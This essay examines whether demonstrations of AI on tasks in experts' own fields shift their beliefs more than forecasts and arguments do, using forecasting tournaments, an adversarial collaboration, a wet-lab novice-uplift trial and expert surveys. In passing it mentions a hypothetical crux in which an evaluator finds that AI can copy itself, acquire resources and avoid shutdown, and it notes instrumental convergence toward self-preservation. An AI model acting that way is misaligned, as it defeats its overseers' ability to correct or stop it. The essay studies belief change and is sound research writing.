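# Why demonstrations in their own field change experts' beliefs about AI when forecasts do not

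## What is the claim, and what counts as a demonstration or a forecast?

Governments, companies and scientists now have to judge what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and what it will soon be able to do. Some of their evidence comes from forecasts, which give probabilities or dates for things that have not yet happened, and some comes from demonstrations, in which an audience sees a system perform a real task. Some people who work on AI policy believe that experts and officials disregard forecasts but change their minds when they see a system succeed at work they know. That belief is a hypothesis and may be wrong.

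Suppose an official looks after a government department's computer systems. In June 2026 she finds the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), a question that 67 forecasters answered over six months. Their last combined forecast was a 4% chance of such an attack before 1 July. She reads it and moves on. A few weeks later she watches an AI model search the source code of a program her staff use and find a flaw that an attacker could exploit. This second scene is realistic. Tarre (2026), in *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code*, reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was running Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on federal software in a pilot.

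The two experiences differ in format, but they also bear on different claims. The 4% is the forecast probability that an attacker with ties to a state will make substantial use of AI and measurably disrupt critical infrastructure in one of 19 countries (a two-hour outage would count). The flaw on the screen is evidence about whether a model can find flaws. She could accept both without contradiction, and if she had feared a 20% chance of such an attack, the forecast should have made her less worried. Most people would guess that seeing the flaw does more to change her mind, but a fair test has to keep the claim the same and vary only how the evidence is presented.

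### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that demonstrations persuade and forecasts have no effect. Few people would say this outright, but CivAI, a non-profit that shows live AI software to officials and civic groups, comes close. It offers its demonstrations in place of "research papers and abstract discussion" and calls them "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". CivAI has given more than 100 briefings since 2023, which suggests demand for demonstrations but doesn't show how many listeners changed their minds, or about what. "Incontrovertible" is also too strong. People who use a system can be sure of what it did while they used it, but its implications are as open to dispute as before.

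One good study in which experts revised their beliefs after reading a forecast would disprove the strong form of the claim. So would a demonstration that did not change a competent audience's beliefs.

The weak form of the claim is that demonstrations change some beliefs, for some people, more than forecasts do. It is much more plausible than the strong form, but also easier to defend carelessly, because any counterexample can be dismissed as involving the wrong people or the wrong belief. To make it testable, its defenders have to name in advance the audience, the belief, and the forecast that the demonstration should influence people more than.

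Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, recounts a case that seems to support the claim. In early 2023 an economics professor bet publicly that no AI would reliably score an A on his exam before 2029. Three months later OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class, and he conceded. This was a domain demonstration, meaning a demonstration on a task from the audience's own field, whose difficulty they can judge. But it is only one anecdote, and the professor was unusual because he had committed himself in advance to a result that would prove him wrong, which most sceptics never do.

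### How much the audience can check

Several other kinds of evidence fall between a bare probability and hands-on use of an AI system. Here they are in order of how much an audience can check for itself.

| Evidence | What it is | What the audience can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A stated probability or date for something that has not yet happened | The forecaster's past record and, once the date has passed, the outcome | The number |
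| Argument | A chain of reasons for a conclusion | Whether each step follows | The premises about the world |
| Benchmark score | A system's result on a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking | The tasks, if they are public, and with some skill the score | That the tasks stand for real work |
| Reported trial result | Someone else's account of trying the system on a real task | The method, as far as the account goes | That the account is accurate and complete |
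| Watched demonstration | A real task that the system performs in front of the audience | What happened on that occasion | The choice of task, and any failures offstage |
| Hands-on trial | A session in which the audience sets the tasks and uses the system | Success and failure on tasks of its own choosing | That those few tasks are typical |

Forecasts are at the top of the table because even the outcome is only weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. The attack in the RAND question did not happen, but anyone who had put the chance at 20% or 40% also thought that was more likely than an attack. An official with a single forecast cannot tell whether the forecaster is good or lucky, because that takes a long run of forecasts.

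Benchmark scores are more solid evidence, at least for a specialist. Karnofsky describes GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with or working towards doctorates in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled outsiders with half an hour per question and full use of the web got 34%. OpenAI's o1 model passed the expert score within a year of the test's publication. A chemist can read the chemistry questions and judge how hard they are, but a minister has to take both the difficulty and the score on trust, and then work out what the score means. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), criticises companies that test models on narrow tasks and then claim broad abilities such as "reasoning". The human scores used for comparison can also be unreliable. Karnofsky notes that the estimate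 of human performance on ImageNet, for years the leading test of image recognition, was based on two people.

A reported trial result concerns a real task, but the account of it can change in retelling. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, quotes two accounts of the same tests, which Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. An unnamed official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, had earlier told a Senate hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". Identifying a vulnerability is a smaller feat than using it to break in. The people who ran the tests presumably know which happened, but a newspaper reader cannot find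 out.

Evidence that people can check more fully is not always better. A written report of a trial with several hundred participants may be far stronger evidence than a polished ten-minute demonstration, and a person who spends an hour with a chatbot may happen to ask only for things it does well. The order also depends on the observer. A programmer can rerun a public benchmark at home. An AI's performance on an economics exam is a domain demonstration for an economist, but a general would have to ask someone else whether it was impressive.

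### Four things that may change

If the official changes her mind after watching the model find the flaw, she may have revised her beliefs about what AI can do now, what it will do in a few years, or how much harm it is likely to cause. She may also have changed how much money she asks for or what rule she drafts. Advocates tend to call all of these "getting it", but one change can easily happen without the others, because each step from one to the next needs a premise that the demonstration does not supply.

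To predict what AI will be able to do from what it can do now, an expert needs a view on the rate of progress. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees of Anthropic. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of the employees and only 39% of the public expected that by 2030 it would be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. More than half of the employees thought it would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Present experience may even suggest the opposite of the likely trend. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, call the technology "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". If they are right, trying an everyday chatbot could leave someone with a less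 accurate picture of the next few years than a good forecast would.

How much risk future AI capabilities create depends on what people, institutions and defences do in the meantime. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 10% probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks by 2030, and 2% if AI is only a capable assistant by then. Beliefs about capability therefore matter, but an expert who is certain of very rapid progress can still think catastrophe unlikely. Some respondents, for example, expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

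A survey asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that the median specialist put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached benchmarks such as matching expert teams at solving problems in virology experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that respondents' estimates fell back close to where they had started if models were closed and protected against misuse, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA was compulsory. A demonstration of an AI's virology skill would therefore do little to alarm someone who expects those safeguards.

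People who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about policy, because policy also depends on what harm a rule would do and whom it would hinder. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Finley reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives objected. They agreed that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, though "not uniquely good", but argued that it was dangerous to take such tools away from defenders. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey also split over Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold Mythos from general release. Panelists who expected governments to soon restrict a model took the decision as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected later restrictions argued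 that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of state action.

People can also change their behaviour without changing their beliefs about risk. An agency may scan its code with Mythos because the tool saves time, even if nobody there has an opinion about catastrophe. A study that records only adoption, or only how impressed an audience was, cannot show whether demonstrations make people more worried or more willing to regulate.

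### Priors, updates and randomised trials

To compare how far people's beliefs move, a researcher has to know where they started. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing new evidence, and an update is the change in that probability afterwards. If the official gave a 10% chance that a model could find a serious flaw in her department's software within a day, and 70% after watching one do it, her prior was 10% and her update was 60 percentage points. How big the update should be depends on her prior and on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A colleague who started at 95% can rise by at most 5 points, so a small update from him isn't a sign of stubbornness.

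The same goes for forecasts. A reader who already gave the cyberattack a 4% chance has no reason to revise her estimate when she learns that the crowd also gave it 4%. She has taken the forecast seriously and agrees with it, so her unchanged estimate is not evidence for the strong claim.

Measuring people before and after is still not enough, because those who see a lot of AI at work have usually chosen to. Sacher and colleagues found that 26% of US adults who use AI at work, and 59% of Anthropic's employees, said a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with it. The researchers think the two groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, and doubt that they hold different theories of the labour market. The gap could arise because first-hand experience changes beliefs, but also because people who already believe in AI apply for jobs at AI companies, or because employees are inclined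 to think well of their company's product.

A randomised trial, which assigns people or places to conditions by chance, can separate these explanations. An experimenter might recruit 400 officials and toss a coin to decide whether each official reads a forecast of how well AI models will find software flaws next year or watches a current model find one. Everyone answers the same questions about next year's models before and after. Since only the coin decides who sees what, the two groups should be alike on average in expertise, enthusiasm and everything else, including things the experimenter never thought to measure. If one group then changes its answers more than the other by a margin too large for luck, the difference comes from the evidence they saw.

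### Why farmers and doctors

Researchers in other fields have worked on the same problem for a century. Since Seaman Knapp's demonstration farms in the American South, agricultural researchers have studied whether farmers adopt a new seed or method after seeing it succeed on land like their own. Medical researchers have studied detailing, in which drug companies' representatives visit doctors to promote a medicine, and academic detailing, in which independent educators visit doctors to improve their prescribing. A third group, mostly sociologists and economists, has studied how innovations spread and how much their spread depends on trialability, the ease of trying something on a small scale before committing to it.

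Farmers and doctors are comparable to experts and officials because they are skilled people who know their own field better than their visitors do. They are also short of time. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, an account of a competition to turn AI forecasts into policy advice, describes the typical official as having 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. All of these groups are also used to visitors with something to sell. Farmers hear from seed merchants and doctors from drug representatives, while experts and officials hear from AI companies, which may build the model, help to arrange the test and publish research on what the public should expect. Campaigners who warn about AI have no product, but they also want something from the meeting. It can therefore be sensible for people in this position to discount what visitors tell them.

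The comparison is weaker for beliefs about risk. A farmer who sees a neighbour's new variety outgrow the old one learns about the seed he may plant, but an official who watches a model find a flaw often has to draw a conclusion about something else, such as an attack that nobody has yet carried out. Studies of farms and surgeries are therefore mainly evidence about whether seeing a thing work changes people's beliefs about it and whether they go on to use it.

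## Do forecasts and arguments change what experts believe about AI?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether informed people who disagree about the dangers of AI can persuade each other. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other threats took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. One question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, and a world population below 5,000 counted as extinction. Participants had months to talk, could see each other's forecasts, and could win cash prizes for good arguments, which are better conditions for considering the question than most experts or officials will ever have.

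### The persuasion tournament

Forecasters first wrote down their probabilities without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their numbers. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams for a second round of debate and revision. In the last stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and everyone could revise once more. Participants had to explain their numbers at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

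The organisers could not pay for accuracy in forecasts about 2100, because nobody will know for decades who was right. Instead, they gave cash to the forecasters whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most helpful. They also rewarded forecasters for how closely they predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. This gave participants a reason to learn how the other side thought, but not to agree with it.

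Before the tournament's debates, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Karger (2023) calls this "minimal convergence" in *Forecasting existential risks*, the working paper on the tournament. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The superforecasters also lowered their estimate, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the experts had persuaded them.

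Even the fall in the experts' forecasts may have had little to do with argument. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the organisers, suggested that news about growing attention to AI safety could have reassured the experts, and warned against putting much weight on the result. The sample was also small. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives final extinction forecasts from only 29 AI experts, compared with 88 superforecasters.

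Participants changed their forecasts little, even though each side learned not only the other's arguments but also that dozens of capable people had studied the same question and reached a figure about ten times higher or lower. That disagreement is evidence too, just as a colleague's different total is a reason to check your own sum. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They think it more likely that people looked for confirmation of what they already believed, because they did not expect to be embarrassed by the result. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. This pattern fits their explanation but concerns only one side, and a superforecaster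 who gives a very low figure for 2100 is equally safe from embarrassment.

Karger's account of the debates suggests a kinder explanation, that participants discounted bare numbers but responded to things they could check. This is only an organiser's impression. Some experts cited the extinction estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Such exchanges made no progress. On other questions, participants revised their forecasts when a teammate pointed out a key fact they had forgotten.

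The tournament's format did not help either. In comments beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant doubted that such complicated subjects could be discussed well in comment threads and said they had wanted to set up calls. Another said they often waited more than a week for feedback, when the reasoning behind the original forecast was no longer fresh in memory, and described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames".

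The two groups agreed more about what to do than about the probabilities. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different threats, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### What would change a sceptic's mind?

The institute's next project dealt with most of the complaints about format. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic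 put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

The Forecasting Research Institute calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell only from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes were unrelated to the arguments they had heard.

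A fall from 25% to 20% and a rise from 0.10% to 0.12% are similar in size when expressed as likelihood ratios, although the fall is much larger in percentage points. The fall would be justified by evidence that is a third more probable if there will be no catastrophe than if there will be one. The rise would be justified by evidence that is a fifth more probable if there will be a catastrophe than if there won't. Both would be weak evidence, so these beliefs changed very little over two months of work.

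The participants also looked for cruxes, which were questions whose answers would have the largest expected effect on a group's probability of catastrophe by 2100. Most of these questions would be settled by 2030. The expected effect depends on how far each possible answer would move the group's probability and how likely the group thinks that answer is. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger says that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%.

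If one person held these beliefs, such a finding would be strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 10. But that person is 99% sure that no such finding will come, and its absence would lower their estimate only from 0.1% to about 0.09%. Sceptics can therefore expect to keep their views even though a particular result could change them a great deal. For the median pair of participants, one of the best cruxes was expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

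The institute reports that sceptics typically found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive but would revise their views after "real-world demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities". This is the closest these debates come to supporting the belief that demonstrations change experts' minds when forecasts do not, but the sceptics were only predicting their own reactions. People who say in advance what would convince them may find reasons to doubt it when they see it, and the project ended before anyone could check.

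The sceptics' condition is also narrower than it sounds. The crux was an outside evaluator's conclusion about danger, which the sceptics could have read in a report without watching the trial. Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI turned out to be poor cruxes, although people often discuss them as if they would settle the matter. Both groups already expected AI to surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. Showing the sceptics a model that is very good at someone's job would therefore mostly confirm what they already believed.

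They disagreed mainly about what happens afterwards and how quickly. The median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust arguments with several steps. The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, giving median probabilities of 30% and 40% for a range of very bad outcomes from AI. It is hard to think of a short demonstration that could show which starting point is better.

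### Did the forecasts deserve more trust?

The poor record of early AI forecasts gives some support to the sceptics' preference for demonstrated facts. *AI forecasting two years in* describes forecasts of AI scores on several tests, including MATH (competition maths problems) and MMLU (exams from secondary school to postgraduate level). In the first year, the actual results were at the far upper end of what the forecasters thought possible. The organiser and the experts they discussed the matter with had also underestimated progress.

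Forecasters in the persuasion tournament also underestimated how fast AI would progress, and superforecasters, the generalists with the best forecasting records, did worse than domain experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

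Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there it made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to show an advantage over that rule.

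More recent forecasts of AI have been better. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 that 421 people made in an AI Digest survey.

| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
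| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most benchmark results well but were worse at predicting what AI would mean beyond benchmarks. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that the models could give people without expertise much help in creating such a threat.

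The AI Digest had recruited these forecasters mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They still underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half, even though a sceptical official might have dismissed their forecasts as hype. However, they overestimated public concern and SWE-bench scores.

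An official who lowered forecasts of AI's near-term abilities because they seemed exaggerated would usually have made them less accurate. The errors were a reason to treat the forecasts as uncertain and, for AI's abilities, mostly a reason to expect more than they predicted. The record is much less informative about extinction. In the tournament, accuracy on the scored questions had almost no correlation with people's views of long-term risk, so it gave no basis for deciding whether a superforecaster who put the risk at 0.38% or an expert who put it at 3% should defer to the other. Karger advises anyone who has to use the figures to try both and see whether the decision changes.

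### Less settled minds

Nearly everyone in the tournament and the adversarial collaboration had volunteered to spend many hours on questions of catastrophe. Most AI researchers have thought less about these questions, so arguments might affect them more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with professional or research experience in AI, two-thirds of them academics. They rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after a short, randomly assigned reading. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that left out existential risk.

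Concern rose slightly after the readings, but too little for Field to show that the texts had any effect, and respondents reacted much the same whichever text they read. This is weak evidence that experts are stubborn. Just 87 respondents got past the reading, about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large difference between the texts. Each text took less than five minutes to read. Before reading, 77% already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so few were left to persuade on that statement.

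Some respondents objected in writing to forecasting itself. One complained that the writers "extrapolate naively from a graph" and added that trends cannot predict the future. Over two or three years, though, individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat roughly this kind of extrapolation. Another respondent saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field thinks much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety. For instance, 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people may read about AI safety because they are already worried.

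An audience at Harvard was easier to persuade. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the probabilities of extinction or permanent disempowerment that 89 people gave before and after the event.

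Among the 15 who had heard or read a little about the subject, nine (60%) raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 31 with moderate familiarity, 39% raised theirs and 10% lowered it. Of the 32 who knew a great deal, 22% raised theirs and 3% lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The groups had started from similar estimates, so greater initial worry does not explain why the better-informed were less likely to raise theirs.

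The audience was unusual in that people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median answer before anyone spoke was in the 40–60% range. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%, although the Harvard version also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the matched results. Some who stayed may have felt that a higher number was expected, and no comparison group heard a different talk. The speaker was also a co-author of the study. Two experts changing their answers is far too few to show that expertise makes anyone more sceptical.

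We would still expect newcomers and the well-informed to differ in this way if both were reasoning properly, because an argument is new evidence only the first time someone hears it. A newcomer moves to 50% on hearing Soares's case, but someone who took account of it years ago may already be at 50% because of it and has no reason to count it again.

But newcomers can also change their estimates for bad reasons. In a survey that accompanied the tournament, members of the public gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When the researchers showed the same people a short list of unlikely events with their true probabilities, the median fell to one in 30 million, although no one had offered them an argument about AI. The Harvard newcomers might have lowered their estimates just as readily after an hour with a persuasive sceptic. Nobody asked them again a month later.

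People who already have a view of AI risk barely change it in response to arguments or other people's forecasts, but people new to the subject do, at least over one evening. An official hearing the case for the first time is probably more like the newcomers at Harvard than like a superforecaster, so the claim that only demonstrations persuade looks doubtful for officials. It could still be true of people with settled views. None of these studies showed participants an AI system at work, and the only evidence that a demonstration would have persuaded the sceptics more is that they said it would.

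## Do experts change their minds when AI is tested in their own field?

In the summer of 2025, a non-profit called Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. It gave 153 people with minimal experience eight weeks to work through a set of tasks without a teacher, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2% of the group with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

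A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute is the best direct measurement so far of how experts respond to a test of AI in their own field. Before the results of the wet lab test came in, researchers asked 77 people to predict them and to estimate how likely a large human-caused disease outbreak was. They repeated the questions three months later, once the forecasters knew the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the two sets of answers.

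| Forecasters | Median forecast of success with AI | Median forecast of success without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The typical forecaster in each group expected AI to help and overestimated how well the beginners would do. Active Site had made the same mistake when planning its trial, assuming that about 40% would succeed with AI and 19% without. The virologists, who know this kind of work best, made the largest errors. There were only 17 of them, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain, but their errors are a reason for caution about demonstrations in an expert's own field. Someone who has done a procedure for years can tell whether another person has done it properly, but may have forgotten how hard it is to learn.

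### A result that lowered concern

Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the probability of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. An outbreak counted if it killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage, whether it started with an accident or an attack.

Some experts changed their minds after AI was tested in their own field, and most of those who did became less worried. An honest demonstration meant to raise concern about AI can therefore lower it.

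The median forecast fell by only a tenth of a percentage point, and 39 of the 65 respondents did not lower theirs. The median's fall was still a third of its earlier value, which is more substantial than it looks because the question also covered outbreaks that involve neither AI nor beginners. Respondents cut their forecasts of what beginners could achieve in a laboratory by much more.

How much the experts should have changed their minds depends on the claim. The trial was very strong evidence against their predictions. If people with AI really had a 27% chance of success, the probability that four or fewer of the 77 would succeed is about one in a million. The trial was much weaker evidence on whether AI helps at all, because so few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so it would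 miss such an effect about 64% of the time. If AI made no difference, the trial would find no significant difference about 95% of the time, using the usual 5% significance threshold. The failure to find a difference therefore favours "no effect" over "doubled odds" by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

There were also signs that AI helped modestly. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and people with AI tended to get further through the other tasks too. An expert could reasonably conclude from these results that beginners are less capable than the expert had thought, but not that AI does not help them.

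Surprise does not seem to explain who changed their minds. Parry and colleagues looked separately at the 15 respondents who had predicted the trial most accurately and so had the least to learn from it. Six of them (40%) lowered their outbreak forecast, the same share as among all 65 respondents. Fifteen people are too few to prove much, but something besides the result may have influenced them. By the second survey, respondents had also seen each other's forecasts. Their answers then covered a much narrower range than before, but either the trial or seeing those forecasts could have caused that.

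The respondents did not test the AI models themselves. They read a result and trusted that Active Site had reported it accurately. Hong and colleagues also surveyed the beginners in the laboratory, some of whom did use the models. Between the second week and the eighth, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Because access was assigned at random, the difference probably comes from using the models or having to do without them. The novices' impressions may have been as unreliable as those of software developers who misjudged how much AI speeds up their own work, but using AI clearly does not always raise people's opinion of it.

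An expert who heard only about Active Site's test of beginners would have had good reason to become less worried, but hearing only about a different test could have justified more worry. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks done at a computer from about 5% to over 17%.

### Do people make the updates they announce?

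Nobody has checked whether the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration would change their minds as they predicted, but the 2025 survey of biology and biosecurity specialists allows a partial check on such predictions. The specialists' median estimate of the epidemic risk in 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to match the best groups of leading virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, according to a comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. If the specialists meant what they had said, their median risk estimate should then have risen about fivefold.

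The Active Site survey began at least four months after o3 reached that level, and its median forecast was again 0.3%. The promised update does not seem to have happened, but the second survey had a different sample, with a larger share of superforecasters. It also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have made its figure higher. Some respondents may not have heard about o3. Others may have expected safeguards to cancel out the added risk, which specialists in the first survey thought was largely possible.

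People may also take a test less seriously once a model has passed it. This can be correct, though it can also be an excuse for never changing one's mind. Active Site's participants used models that did well on written biology tests, but the models made little difference to how many participants finished the work. A proper check of whether experts change their minds would be to show the o3 result to the same 46 specialists and ask them the original question again.

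In the Active Site survey, Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a 2026 repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median outbreak forecast under that assumption was 0.7%. Before the real trial, the median respondent had expected 27% to succeed with AI, yet the median outbreak forecast was only 0.3%. These answers are not strictly inconsistent, because the medians may come from different people and the imagined gap between the groups was wider than the one respondents had predicted. Still, people seem to give a higher risk when asked to suppose a striking result than when they already expect something like it. If so, experts' answers about what would change their minds are a poor guide to how much their views will change.

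After learning the first trial's result, the experts gave a median forecast of 7% success with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

### Nine months of AI progress

Trials like Active Site's are rare. Most experts learn about AI from news, papers and their own use of it, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives some idea of how much these sources change their views. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panelists answered on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale, on which credit cards rate 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10.

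Experts who answered both times raised their average by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, and members of the public by only 0.07. The small rise in the averages hides some large changes in opposite directions. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, this time because superforecasters raised their average more than experts did.

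People who had expected AI to improve quickly had no reason to revise their answers when it did, which may explain why the change over nine months was only 0.20, a fifth of the distance between electricity and agriculture. It is harder to argue that the experts had no reason to revise their short-term forecasts. During the second survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

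The panel doesn't show what caused any of these changes. A superforecaster who went from 7 to 8 may have watched a model do their job, read a persuasive forecast or noticed how much money companies were spending. To identify the cause, we need cases in which experts say what changed their minds.

### Knuth's open problem

Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, was unimpressed by ChatGPT in 2023. According to cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai*, he asked it 20 questions, saw it invent the chapter structure of a novel, and concluded that it was "studying the task of how to fake it". Three years later, he opened his note *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) with "Shock! Shock!" and explained that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had just solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks.

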